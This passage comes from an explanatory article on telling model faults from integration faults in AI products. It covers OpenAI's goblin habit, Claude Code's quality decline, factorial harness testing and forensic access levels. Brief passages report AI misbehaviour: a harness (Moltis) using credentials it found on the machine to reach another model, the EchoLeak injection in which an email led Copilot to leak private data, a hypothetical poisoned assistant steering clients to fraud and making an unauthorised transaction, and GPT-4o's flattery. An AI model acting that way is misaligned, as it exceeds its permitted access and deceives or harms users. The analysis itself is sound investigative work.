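OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published six days later, reached the opposite conclusion. It describes a harmless but well-defined failure in which OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose again, more noticeably, with GPT-5.4.

Responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)). ChatGPT produced this personality with a system prompt with instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, so the prompt was an obvious possible cause.

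A before-and-after comparison could have strengthened that suspicion. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin use fell by 3.2% under the default personality and rose by 3,881.4% under Nerdy. Compared with the default personality, the whole increase seems to come from the Nerdy prompt. But if the prompt's wording stayed the same, the prompt alone can't explain why the newer model produced about 40 times as many goblins, so something about the model must have changed how it responded to the prompt.

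OpenAI looked for that change in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks without either word. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured outputs with one of these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

This still didn't explain goblins in ordinary conversations, so the researchers tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The rewards applied only to responses with the prompt, but the habit had spread to those without it. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of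 goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. An analyst who looked only at that drop would have wrongly blamed the personality's prompt alone. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction discouraging the habit to Codex, its coding agent, but a company that uses GPT-5.5 through the API has to write its own.

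### The observation that decided each case

Both investigations depended on how the model behaved without the suspected integration. Anthropic reported that Claude models reached through the API did not show the decline, which made the weights a less likely cause. Its engineers could then measure the prompt's effect by removing lines from it without changing the model. In OpenAI's case, the habit grew even in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which suggested that it came from training.

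In both cases, the improvement after removing an integration change was weaker evidence. Retiring Nerdy helped even though the habit was learned, because that prompt brought it out especially strongly. Likewise, restoring high effort in Claude Code could have compensated for a model that had become worse. The API comparison is the evidence against that possibility, so ruling it out depends heavily on whether the comparison is right.

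Both accounts come from the companies concerned. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits from a finding that the models were sound, although it had to admit to three mistakes in its own product. OpenAI accepted a fault in training, but the fault, a tendency to mention goblins, was embarrassing and did the company little harm. Neither account includes the raw data, and Anthropic does not name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop.

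### Outside measurements

Stella Laurenzo, a user, conducted the largest outside study of Claude Code, analysing 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Laurenzo found that Claude used to research before editing but had begun to edit first. InfoQ judges that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified.

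The dates match less well. In Laurenzo's analysis, reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Opus 4.6 had launched on 9 February with a new default that lets the model decide how long to reason. He also pointed out that Claude Code had begun hiding reasoning from users, which keeps it out of saved session files and can distort an analysis of them. But according to the website vibecodehq, the hiding began on 5 March, so it is a poor explanation for a drop in February. The new default fits the timing better. Part of what users noticed may therefore have a cause that Anthropic's April account leaves out.

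The same rollout shows that a close match in dates can be misleading. According to vibecodehq, an independent complaint about quality appeared on 8 March, the day the share of hidden reasoning passed 50%. But Cherny says that hiding the reasoning affects only the display. The default effort had been lowered four days before the complaint, and that change is the more plausible cause.

Other outside figures are harder to use. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security company TrustedSec, which measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is far more than 3%, but it combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, and may reflect several changes at once. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the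 older Opus 4.1. This is little evidence that the models got worse, at least in security.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. With 50 tasks, a change must be at least about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 with 1,400. The length limit lasted four days, or about 200 tasks, so the tracker would probably have missed a three-point drop. It would also have missed the reasoning bug if each task started in a new session.

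Outsiders had noticed the goblin habit before OpenAI explained it, as the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* shows. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted creature words for successive GPT models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the plot and Arena's comment that it gives the models no instruction against goblins. This supports the view that the habit didn't depend on ChatGPT's or Codex's prompts.

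*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports tests through the API that found few goblins. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned one, either with the Codex system prompt or with no system prompt. The article treats this as evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI reported such a cause shortly afterward. The habit appeared in metaphors, which the short test questions didn't call for, and ten runs are too few to rule out an occasional habit. Not seeing a failure in a test is weak evidence unless the test recreates the conditions in which the failure occurred.

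Complaints from users of other products make a poor comparison group. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?* (Jaeger), a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported buggy code and unfinished plans with the same model. This is weak evidence of a fault in Opus 4.6, because Cursor has its own harness, which may have changed too. A reply in the thread also linked to the complaints about Claude Code, so people on the two forums were reading each other's reports. Running the same tasks through Claude Code and the API on the same days would have been a much better test.

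### Pitfalls of timing evidence

Several changes can arrive on the same day. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, introduced a higher effort level, "xhigh", with it, and added the length limit. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 that day got all three. Brown, who sells access to many companies' models, reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code's success rate rose from about 54% to 65% with Opus 4.7, and credits the model. Brown may be right, but the higher effort could explain part of the gain. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 are a useful comparison because they got the length limit without the new model.

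The 4 March release had the same problem. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that the release lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 and moved people from Opus 4 and 4.1 to Opus 4.6. For some of them, the model and the effort setting changed together.

When releases are frequent, an analyst who searches backwards from a complaint will nearly always find one to blame. The changelog lists 38 releases between 4 March and 18 April, never more than five days apart. It is safer to first ask what kind of change could produce the symptom. Even then, two changes may fit. Anthropic believes the reasoning bug used up customers' allowances faster because it kept making the cached text useless. But Brunelle, in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, reports that an update in early April also cut the cache's lifetime from an hour to five minutes, which could have had a similar effect.

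Companies also make changes without announcing them. The changelog entries for 26 March omit the deletion of old reasoning, and those for 16 April omit the length limit. An outsider who relied on the changelog would have known about only one of the three changes. Outsiders can instead collect evidence in advance by sending a fixed set of questions every day and saving the complete inputs and replies. A deployer can also save the full system prompt each day and compare it with the previous day's.

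Different users may get the same change weeks apart. Anthropic reports reversing the effort setting on 7 April, but the changelog entry for that day covers only API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise users. Anthropic later noted the same change for Pro and Max subscribers, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* dates to 22 April. An analyst who used 7 April for everyone would count two weeks of medium effort as high effort. An announced reversal may also be incomplete. InfoQ mentions a user who found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

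Staggered dates can help an analyst who knows them. Team and Max subscribers both got medium effort on 4 March, but Team subscribers returned to high effort 15 days before Max subscribers did. Comparing how the two groups' results changed after 7 April would help isolate the effect of effort, because both groups got the bug fix and the length limit. The comparison assumes that the two groups' work didn't change in different ways.

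The comparison group has to contain only products that haven't changed yet. Suppose the airline updates its model in March and the rail operator makes the same update in May, and the update causes more failures as conversations get longer over the summer. Between April and June, the rail operator's failure rate rises by five points and the airline's by two. Subtracting the airline's rise leaves three points, which is too low an estimate of the update's effect because the update also caused the airline's rise.

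Finally, a failure that starts with a model update may come from a prompt written for the old model. Suppose the airline's old model gave vague answers, so the airline told it always to give a definite one. The new model follows that instruction more closely and invents a refund period when it can't find one. The failure begins on the day of the update and ends if the airline goes back to the old model, so it looks like a fault in the new weights, but deleting the instruction would also end it. In the example with 20 chatbots, some of the three points left for the model could come from prompts like this.

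Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.2, which describes a test on small programming tasks. Adding a single sentence telling the model that it owned the code raised the share of runs in which it merged duplicated code from under 10% to about 75%. The length limit in Claude Code was risky because Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to older models. Anthropic's engineers have since added a rule to their coding tool's standing instructions that restricts such prompt changes to the model they are meant for.

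## Swap models and integrations in a controlled test

Existing products show only the combinations that companies happened to build, so an analyst who wants to test model A without template K may have to build that product. A crossed test, which statisticians call a factorial experiment, runs each of several models in each of several integrations and gives every combination the same questions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the minimum at two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, software environment, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules.

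### Building the combinations

The analyst first rebuilds the failing integration from one affected company's files and logs, using the complete system prompt, tool descriptions, exact harness version, settings, and policy documents as they stood on the date of the failure. The analyst then runs the rebuilt chatbot on model A. If the original gave the 60-day rule in 12% of replies and the rebuilt one never gives it in 100 replies, the rebuild is missing something that matters, and the analyst has to find it before continuing the test.

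The second model should come from a different developer, because related models often share faults. It should also be about as capable as model A, or the test may only show that weaker models make more mistakes. The second integration could be borrowed from a ticket seller whose chatbot quotes the correct policy, to test whether anything in the failing integration matters. To test template K alone, it should be a copy of the failing integration with only K replaced.

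If possible, both models should run on the same serving software. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this by testing open-weight models on their own machines. With closed models, changing the model also changes the service, so the result applies to the combination. Wang and colleagues also traced each harness's network connections before including it in the study. They rejected Moltis, which had found login credentials on the machine and used them to get its answers from a different model elsewhere.

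Every combination needs the same limits on time and steps, though equal limits can still be unfair. OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in that study, normally caps model output at about 16,000 tokens. The cap cut off tool calls in 15 of 32 tasks, so the researchers raised it. The analyst should record any such change, because it makes the comparison fairer but the harness less like the product people use.

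The scoring also needs to be tested. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents download and clean trade records. Its original scoring program gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987 out of 1. For the refund chatbots, the analyst can write a few dozen replies whose correct scores are known, including "two months" and the true policy, and check that the scorer scores them correctly.

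Finally, the analyst should mix runs of the different combinations instead of finishing one combination before starting the next, so that a temporary problem at the model service affects all of them. Nobody should rerun a conversation because its result looks wrong.

### Why the test needs a fourth combination

Changing the model and the integration one at a time covers only three of the four combinations. The fourth, a new model in a new integration, may seem unnecessary.

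Suppose model A learned the 60-day rule in training and template K also contains it. A new model still repeats the rule from K, and model A still produces it without K. Only the fourth combination, the new model without K, answers correctly. This shows that there were two separate faults, either of which was enough to cause the failure, so the company has to repair both. Without testing the fourth combination, the analyst might conclude that refund questions are hard for any system.

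### Splitting a result into parts

Wang and colleagues describe the result of each run, meaning one pass through all the tasks, as a sum:

y = mean + model + harness + interaction + run error

For the chatbots, "harness" stands for whichever part of the integration the test varies.

- **Mean** is the average result over all models, harnesses and runs.
- **Model** is one model's average across all the harnesses, minus the mean.
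- **Harness** is one harness's average across all the models, minus the mean.
- **Interaction** is the average for one combination, minus the result that the first three terms predict for it.
- **Run error** is the result of a single run, minus the average for its combination.

To find how much each term matters, the researchers square its values and add them up over all the runs. If every combination has the same number of runs, the four totals for model, harness, interaction and run error add up to the total variation in the results, so the researchers can express each one as a share of that variation.

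### A fault that needs both parts

In the example below, model A with template K gives the false rule in 12% of replies, and the other three combinations do so in 2%.

| | Template K | Another template | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Another model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average | 7% | 2% | 4.5% |

Model A's average failure rate is 2.5 points above the 4.5% mean, and so is template K's. Adding both differences to the mean gives an expected rate of 9.5% for the pair. The actual rate is 12%, which leaves an interaction of 2.5 points. The model, template and interaction effects are all 2.5 points in size in every cell, so apart from run error, each accounts for a third of the variation.

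The extra harm occurs only when model A and K are used together. Someone who compared only the averages would miss this and blame the model and the template equally. The company can remove the excess by changing either one, so it can choose the cheaper repair. If it changes the template, though, model A may fail again with another template that has the same feature.

Some interactions depend on the scale, meaning whether the effects are added or multiplied. Suppose the rate is 2% with neither part, 4% with K alone, 6% with model A alone and 12% with both. Adding the two separate increases to the 2% baseline predicts 8%, so there seems to be an interaction of four points. But K alone doubles the rate and model A alone triples it, so multiplying predicts exactly 12% and leaves no interaction. No change of scale can remove the interaction in the table, because neither part has any effect without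 the other.

### Two experiments that disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with each of three harnesses on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and ran each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries after a failed tool call and didn't check the model's work. The improved one shortened the conversation history, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier point when something went wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

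| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The researchers calculated the variance of each model's scores across the three harnesses, which averaged 18.48. The variance across the three models within each harness averaged 2.37, so harness variance was 7.8 times model variance.

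They also counted how often two models swapped ranks when the harness changed, and found six swaps in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, or one solved attempt in 200, so those three are weak evidence that the order really changed.

Wang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They tested five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 8,025 episodes. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. The last row below shows the same formula applied to Zhang and colleagues' coding scores.

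| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average of the medical tasks | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Coding (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.9% | 86.8% | 9.4% | 0.9% |

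### What determines the shares

Both results can be right, because the shares depend on which models, harnesses and tasks are tested. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness, the ratio of harness variance to model variance would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.23. The harnesses would still have mattered just as much to the original three models.

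The range of harnesses matters in the same way. Without the minimal harness, the ratio in the coding test falls to 3.3. Wang and colleagues compared finished products, which are less likely to lack something as basic as a retry. Their ratio was below 1 for all four kinds of task with all five models included, but with only three of the models, the ratio for long patient histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45. The same set of runs can therefore suggest either that the model matters more or that the harness does.

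Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, and don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 applies universally. Their finding is still useful to a company choosing between leading models, but an analyst can't use it to identify which part of a product caused a failure. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio also doesn't measure interactions, because an interaction adds the same amount to both variances. In the example with template K, the ratio is exactly 1.

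Other experiments have found even smaller shares for the harness. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two harnesses across eight scientific fields. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the study's statistical model explained, and the harness for 1.5%. However, the models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, while there were only two harness designs. The researchers measured reasoning ability with separate questions for each field, so the 41.4% isn't directly comparable with the 58% for medical tasks.

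The results can also depend on how success is defined. In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses when success required 80% of the available credit (a correlation of −0.73). When success required full credit, the relationship disappeared (+0.16).

The model and the harness account for a much smaller share of the variation in individual replies than in averages over many tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 pass-or-fail safety results and attributed 1.5% of the variation to the model and 0.5% to the harness. These shares are small because most of the variation in pass-or-fail results comes from chance and from differences between questions. In the example with template K, individual replies have a variance of 0.045 × 0.955, or about 0.043. The model term contributes 0.025², or 1.5% of that, even though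 model A with K fails six times as often as any other combination. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a small average effect also doesn't mean that harnesses are safe, because their effects vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one case.

Testing models with only one harness can make them all look the same, because the harness may do the tasks on which they differ. In ComtradeBench, the original harness retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. In one test, seven models from three providers submitted identical files, and all scored 1.0 against the correct records. When the researchers gave those tasks to the models, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two scored zero.

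### A small test on customer service

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. It is closer to the refund chatbots than coding or medicine are. They ran three models in the four harnesses that come with the benchmark, using the same 15 retail tasks each time. The table gives the average score out of 1.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
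|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, which is only four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied for first place in one harness and came last in another. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reran one combination of model and harness unchanged, its score rose by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867. None of the differences they tested between a model's best and worst harnesses was statistically significant, and the changes in the models' order could easily be chance. The "react" harness was the worst for all three models, which is better evidence of a harness effect than any single gap.

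### Switch off one mechanism at a time

If the crossed test shows that the integration matters, the analyst still has to find which part of it is responsible. Replacing the whole harness changes dozens of things at once. Wang and colleagues therefore built a small harness, MH-Lab, with three mechanisms that they could switch off separately. The mechanisms summarised old parts of a conversation, kept a plan in view and listed every tool for the model. They tested the harness with two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B.

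The clearest fault appeared when the researchers removed the list of tools, so that a model had to search for a tool and run it through a general command called "tool_call". Both models usually found the right tool but tried to call it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call. On the clinical calculations, Qwen did this in 95 of 96 episodes, with an average of 18 rejected calls per episode. It used three times as many tokens but got the same score, so an analyst who looked only at scores would have missed the problem. GPT-OSS lost 0.04 points on those tasks and 0.15 on the hospital websites.

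This fault occurs only when the model calls tools by name and the harness refuses such calls. Developers could train the model to use the general command, or they could let the harness accept the name of any tool that the model has found, as Claude Code already does.

Switching off the summaries had a larger effect. On the hospital websites, Qwen's history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 episodes, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Removing the plan made no clear difference to Qwen's success on those tasks, but GPT-OSS gave up much sooner without it. Its median episode length fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Someone who had tested the plan only with Qwen might have concluded that it was useless.

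Switching off a mechanism is only informative if the mechanism would otherwise operate during the test. With their normal input limits, the commercial and open-source harnesses summarised the conversation in only 2–5% of episodes, so Wang and colleagues gave MH-Lab a lower limit to make summaries more frequent. The same reasoning can rule out possible causes without an experiment. If the airline's harness summarises 3% of conversations, its summaries can't be the direct cause of a failure that occurs in 12% of them.

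Repairing a harness can also expose a weakness in the model. Hermes, one of the five harnesses, hides its browser tools behind a search step. When the researchers switched that step off, Qwen's success rate on 12 website tasks rose from 17% to 50%. GPT-OSS began using the browser in all 24 of its episodes, up from three, but still didn't complete any of the tasks.

For the refund chatbots, the analyst can remove the sample answer from the prompt, restore it, and then change the wording of the search tool's description. The analyst can test retrieval in the same way by supplying the correct passage by hand. If the false rule appears in both the prompt and the tool description, removing only one may make no difference, so the analyst should also try removing both.

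### Tests with many parts

Two models, two prompts, two retrieval designs, two frameworks and two temperature settings already make 32 combinations. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which selects harnesses for training agents, describes a way to use fewer by choosing a subset in which every pair of options from any two components appears equally often.

With two models, two templates and two retrieval designs, four of the eight combinations are enough to meet this condition:

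| Model | Template | Retrieval | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | R | 12% |
| A | Other | Other | 2% |
| Other | K | Other | 2% |
| Other | Other | R | 2% |

The failure rates assume, as before, that only model A with template K causes extra failures, so retrieval design R has no effect. Yet the two combinations that use R average a 7% failure rate, compared with 2% for the other retrieval design. The model and the template show the same gap. A reduced test can therefore make a part with no effect appear to cause failures when two other parts interact. It is useful for narrowing down the possible causes, but the analyst should then test every combination of the parts that remain.

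### Grids with missing combinations

Sometimes a combination can't be tested, which leaves a gap in the grid. In *When Agents Fail*, for example, two DeepSeek models have no results on two benchmarks because they can't process images. An analyst may also want to use public results, in which most combinations are missing.

Item response models offer one way to estimate the gaps. Test designers developed them to compare people who had answered different exam questions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the method to coding agents by giving the model and the harness separate ability scores:

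P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model + harness − difficulty)))

If the model's ability and the harness's ability add up to the task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and a higher total raises it. Once the researchers have estimated each model's ability in some harnesses and each harness's ability with some models, they can predict how well an untested combination will perform.

They checked such predictions by hiding the results of some combinations. The method's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Using only each task's average success rate gave 0.852 and 0.839, so knowing which tasks are hard accounts for much of the accuracy.

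The formula has no interaction term, so it is poorly suited to the problem in this section. Suppose the analyst has tested three of the four combinations, all but model A with template K, and each fails 2% of the time. The method would predict a failure rate of about 2% for the missing pair, when the true rate is 12%. Ge and colleagues warn that treating abilities as separate may stop working as companies train models for particular harnesses.

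Generalizability analysis instead estimates how well a ranking would hold up with different tasks or harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nine benchmarks with 54 models and 13 harnesses, where most combinations were missing. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of model-and-harness pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Public results can therefore be a good guide to which product works best without reliably showing whether its model is the reason.

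For one benchmark, their formula for the reliability of a model ranking is

M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h)).

M is the variance between models, MT the interaction between model and task, MH the interaction between model and harness, and E the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. Suppose M, MT and MH are all 1, and E is 3.29, the value used in their statistical model for pass-or-fail results. Fifty tasks in two harnesses give a reliability of 0.64. Adding tasks can't raise it above 0.67, because MH/h stays the same. Using 25 tasks in four harnesses still takes 100 runs per model, but raises the reliability to 0.76.

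On the real benchmarks, too, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. An analyst who wants to make a general claim about model A should therefore test it in more integrations before adding more tasks.

Most of these benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so the individual estimates are uncertain. Hardy and colleagues also point out that statistical assumptions can't replace missing links between groups of results. Where the groups don't overlap, the analyst still has to run a new combination.

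### How many runs

To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed for each combination is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power at a 5% significance level. The test therefore detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five, and gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference.

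| Difference the test should detect | Runs per combination |
|---|---|
| 12% against 2% | about 100 |
| 4% against 2% | about 1,140 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | about 23,500 |
| Interaction, if one pair fails 12% of the time and the other three 2% | about 130 |
| Interaction, if one pair fails 4% of the time and the other three 2% | about 1,900 |

The first three rows compare two combinations. Estimating an interaction takes more runs because the estimate includes the random error of all four combinations. In the last row, the whole test needs about 7,600 runs.

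These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. If the analyst asks 20 questions 57 times each, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,140 runs estimate the overall failure rate only about as precisely as 170 independent runs would. Using the same questions in every combination recovers some of the lost precision, but using more questions is better. *When Agents Fail* accounts for this correlation by resampling whole tasks when it calculates its margins of error.

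A test with many episodes overall can still have few in each group. Wang and colleagues ran 8,025 episodes, but each combination of model and harness had only 69 to 96 episodes of any one kind of task. They looked for the best harness for each of the five models on each of the four kinds of task. The best harness's lead was statistically distinguishable from zero in only two of those 20 cases.

### From the test to the original failure

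Benchmark scores measure how often agents complete tasks, not how often they cause a rare harm. In the medical tests, the share of episodes with an answer often differed between harnesses, by up to 54 percentage points on the clinical calculations and patient histories. When Wang and colleagues compared only questions that every harness had answered, the scores usually differed by 0.02 to 0.06. A harness that often fails to answer gets a low score, but it may be no more likely to invent a refund rule. Missing answers, like refusals, therefore need to be counted separately.

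Rare failures may not appear in a test. If 1,140 runs produce no false rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.26%. At that rate, a company with a million conversations a year would give the false rule in about 2,600 of them.

A rebuilt integration also differs from the original. It may lack the live booking system, the load on the company's servers or a document that someone has since deleted. Test customers also behave differently from real ones. In the tau-bench experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models under test, played the customer. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the version of the model that failed.

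The analyst can check the rebuilt chatbot by comparing its failure rate with the original's rate on similar questions in saved conversations. If the original gave the false rule in 12% of replies and the rebuilt one does so in 4%, the test may have found only one of several causes. If the company agrees, the analyst can apply the proposed fix to a random half of the company's real conversations and see whether the false rule becomes less common in that half.

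## Reach a finding with the access available

Few analysts can run every test described so far. A journalist can question the three refund chatbots but can't read their prompts, while the airline can read its own prompt but can't inspect the model's weights. Analysts therefore need to know which explanations they can tell apart with the evidence they have, and which missing records matter most.

### Who can see what

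*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment (prompts, logs, retrieved documents and records of tool calls) but not the weights. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing. Real access is often patchier. For example, an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt.

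The paper follows an invented incident through all three levels. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, malicious instructions in the input, a model update and weak checks on transactions.

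The model provider has white-box access and links the steering with high confidence to poisoned examples in the model's later training. The firm has grey-box access and finds that the suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only transcripts, so it studies a surrogate model that approximates the original. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but it can't tell whether the cause is in the model or in the input. The provider has also updated the model since the incident, so the regulator can no longer test the version that failed.

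Even in this example, the provider may be too confident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and don't prove causation. A provider may also know little about a customer's integration. It could trace the 60-day rule to shop pages in its training data and never learn that the customer's template contains the same rule.

For the refund chatbots, access would typically look like this:

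| Investigator | Can examine | Can test | Often can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Replies and public documentation | Repeated questions; the model through its API, if available | What the prompt and retrieved documents contained |
| Deployer | Its own prompts, code, documents and logs | Other models, prompts, settings and hosts | What happened in training; what other deployers use |
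| Regulator | Replies and whatever companies provide | The same questions across many products | Anything the companies didn't keep or needn't provide |
| Model provider | Weights, training data and service records | Earlier versions and different serving software | How each deployer assembled the input |

A regulator can sometimes get more than transcripts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information about general-purpose models, and access to the models themselves, began on 2 August 2026. Under the amended AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, can also request information about some AI systems and inspect the companies involved. These powers cover systems whose maker also developed the model, with some exceptions, and systems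 within very large online platforms and search engines. They would not normally cover an airline's chatbot built on another company's model. National authorities would supervise the chatbot and the Commission would supervise the model, so they might have to share evidence to tell whether a fault came from the model or from how the airline integrated it.

### Records to request

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) connects possible causes to the records that can test them. It distinguishes system factors, such as training and system prompts, from contextual factors, such as unclear tasks, faulty tools and misleading documents. It also describes "cognitive errors", such as overlooking a relevant fact, without assuming that the system thinks like a person. The system factors include both training and the harness, so an analyst has to split that category to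 separate model faults from integration faults.

Two incidents from 2025 show why change logs matter. In April, GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update, and OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to cause this. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in its system prompt. Users could see that each chatbot was behaving oddly, but they needed the company's account to learn whether the cause was training or the prompt.

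EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues conclude that the harness failed to filter the email, but they can't tell from the public record whether the model mistook the email's hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences. Even the reasoning might not settle it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

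An analyst should ask for logs and a copy of the retrieval store first, and for documentation later, because some records disappear quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the complete input to a model is usually lost with the request unless somebody logs it. The weights last longer but normally stay with the provider. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store none. A deployer with such an agreement has to save its own logs.

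In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card to accompany benchmark results. Its fields include tools, context rules, retries, stopping rules, checks and human approval points. It has no separate field for the text or source of the system prompt, which investigators of the refund chatbots would need. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) propose a fuller record that also identifies the model, the sources of its instructions and any changes during a run. The request list below combines these proposals with the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

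| Item | What to request | What the analyst can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, host and dates of use | That a later test used the model that failed |
| Prompts | Complete input for failed and successful conversations, and the source of any copied text | That the integration didn't supply the false rule |
| Tools | Descriptions, versions, calls, results and errors | That the model had correct information from its tools |
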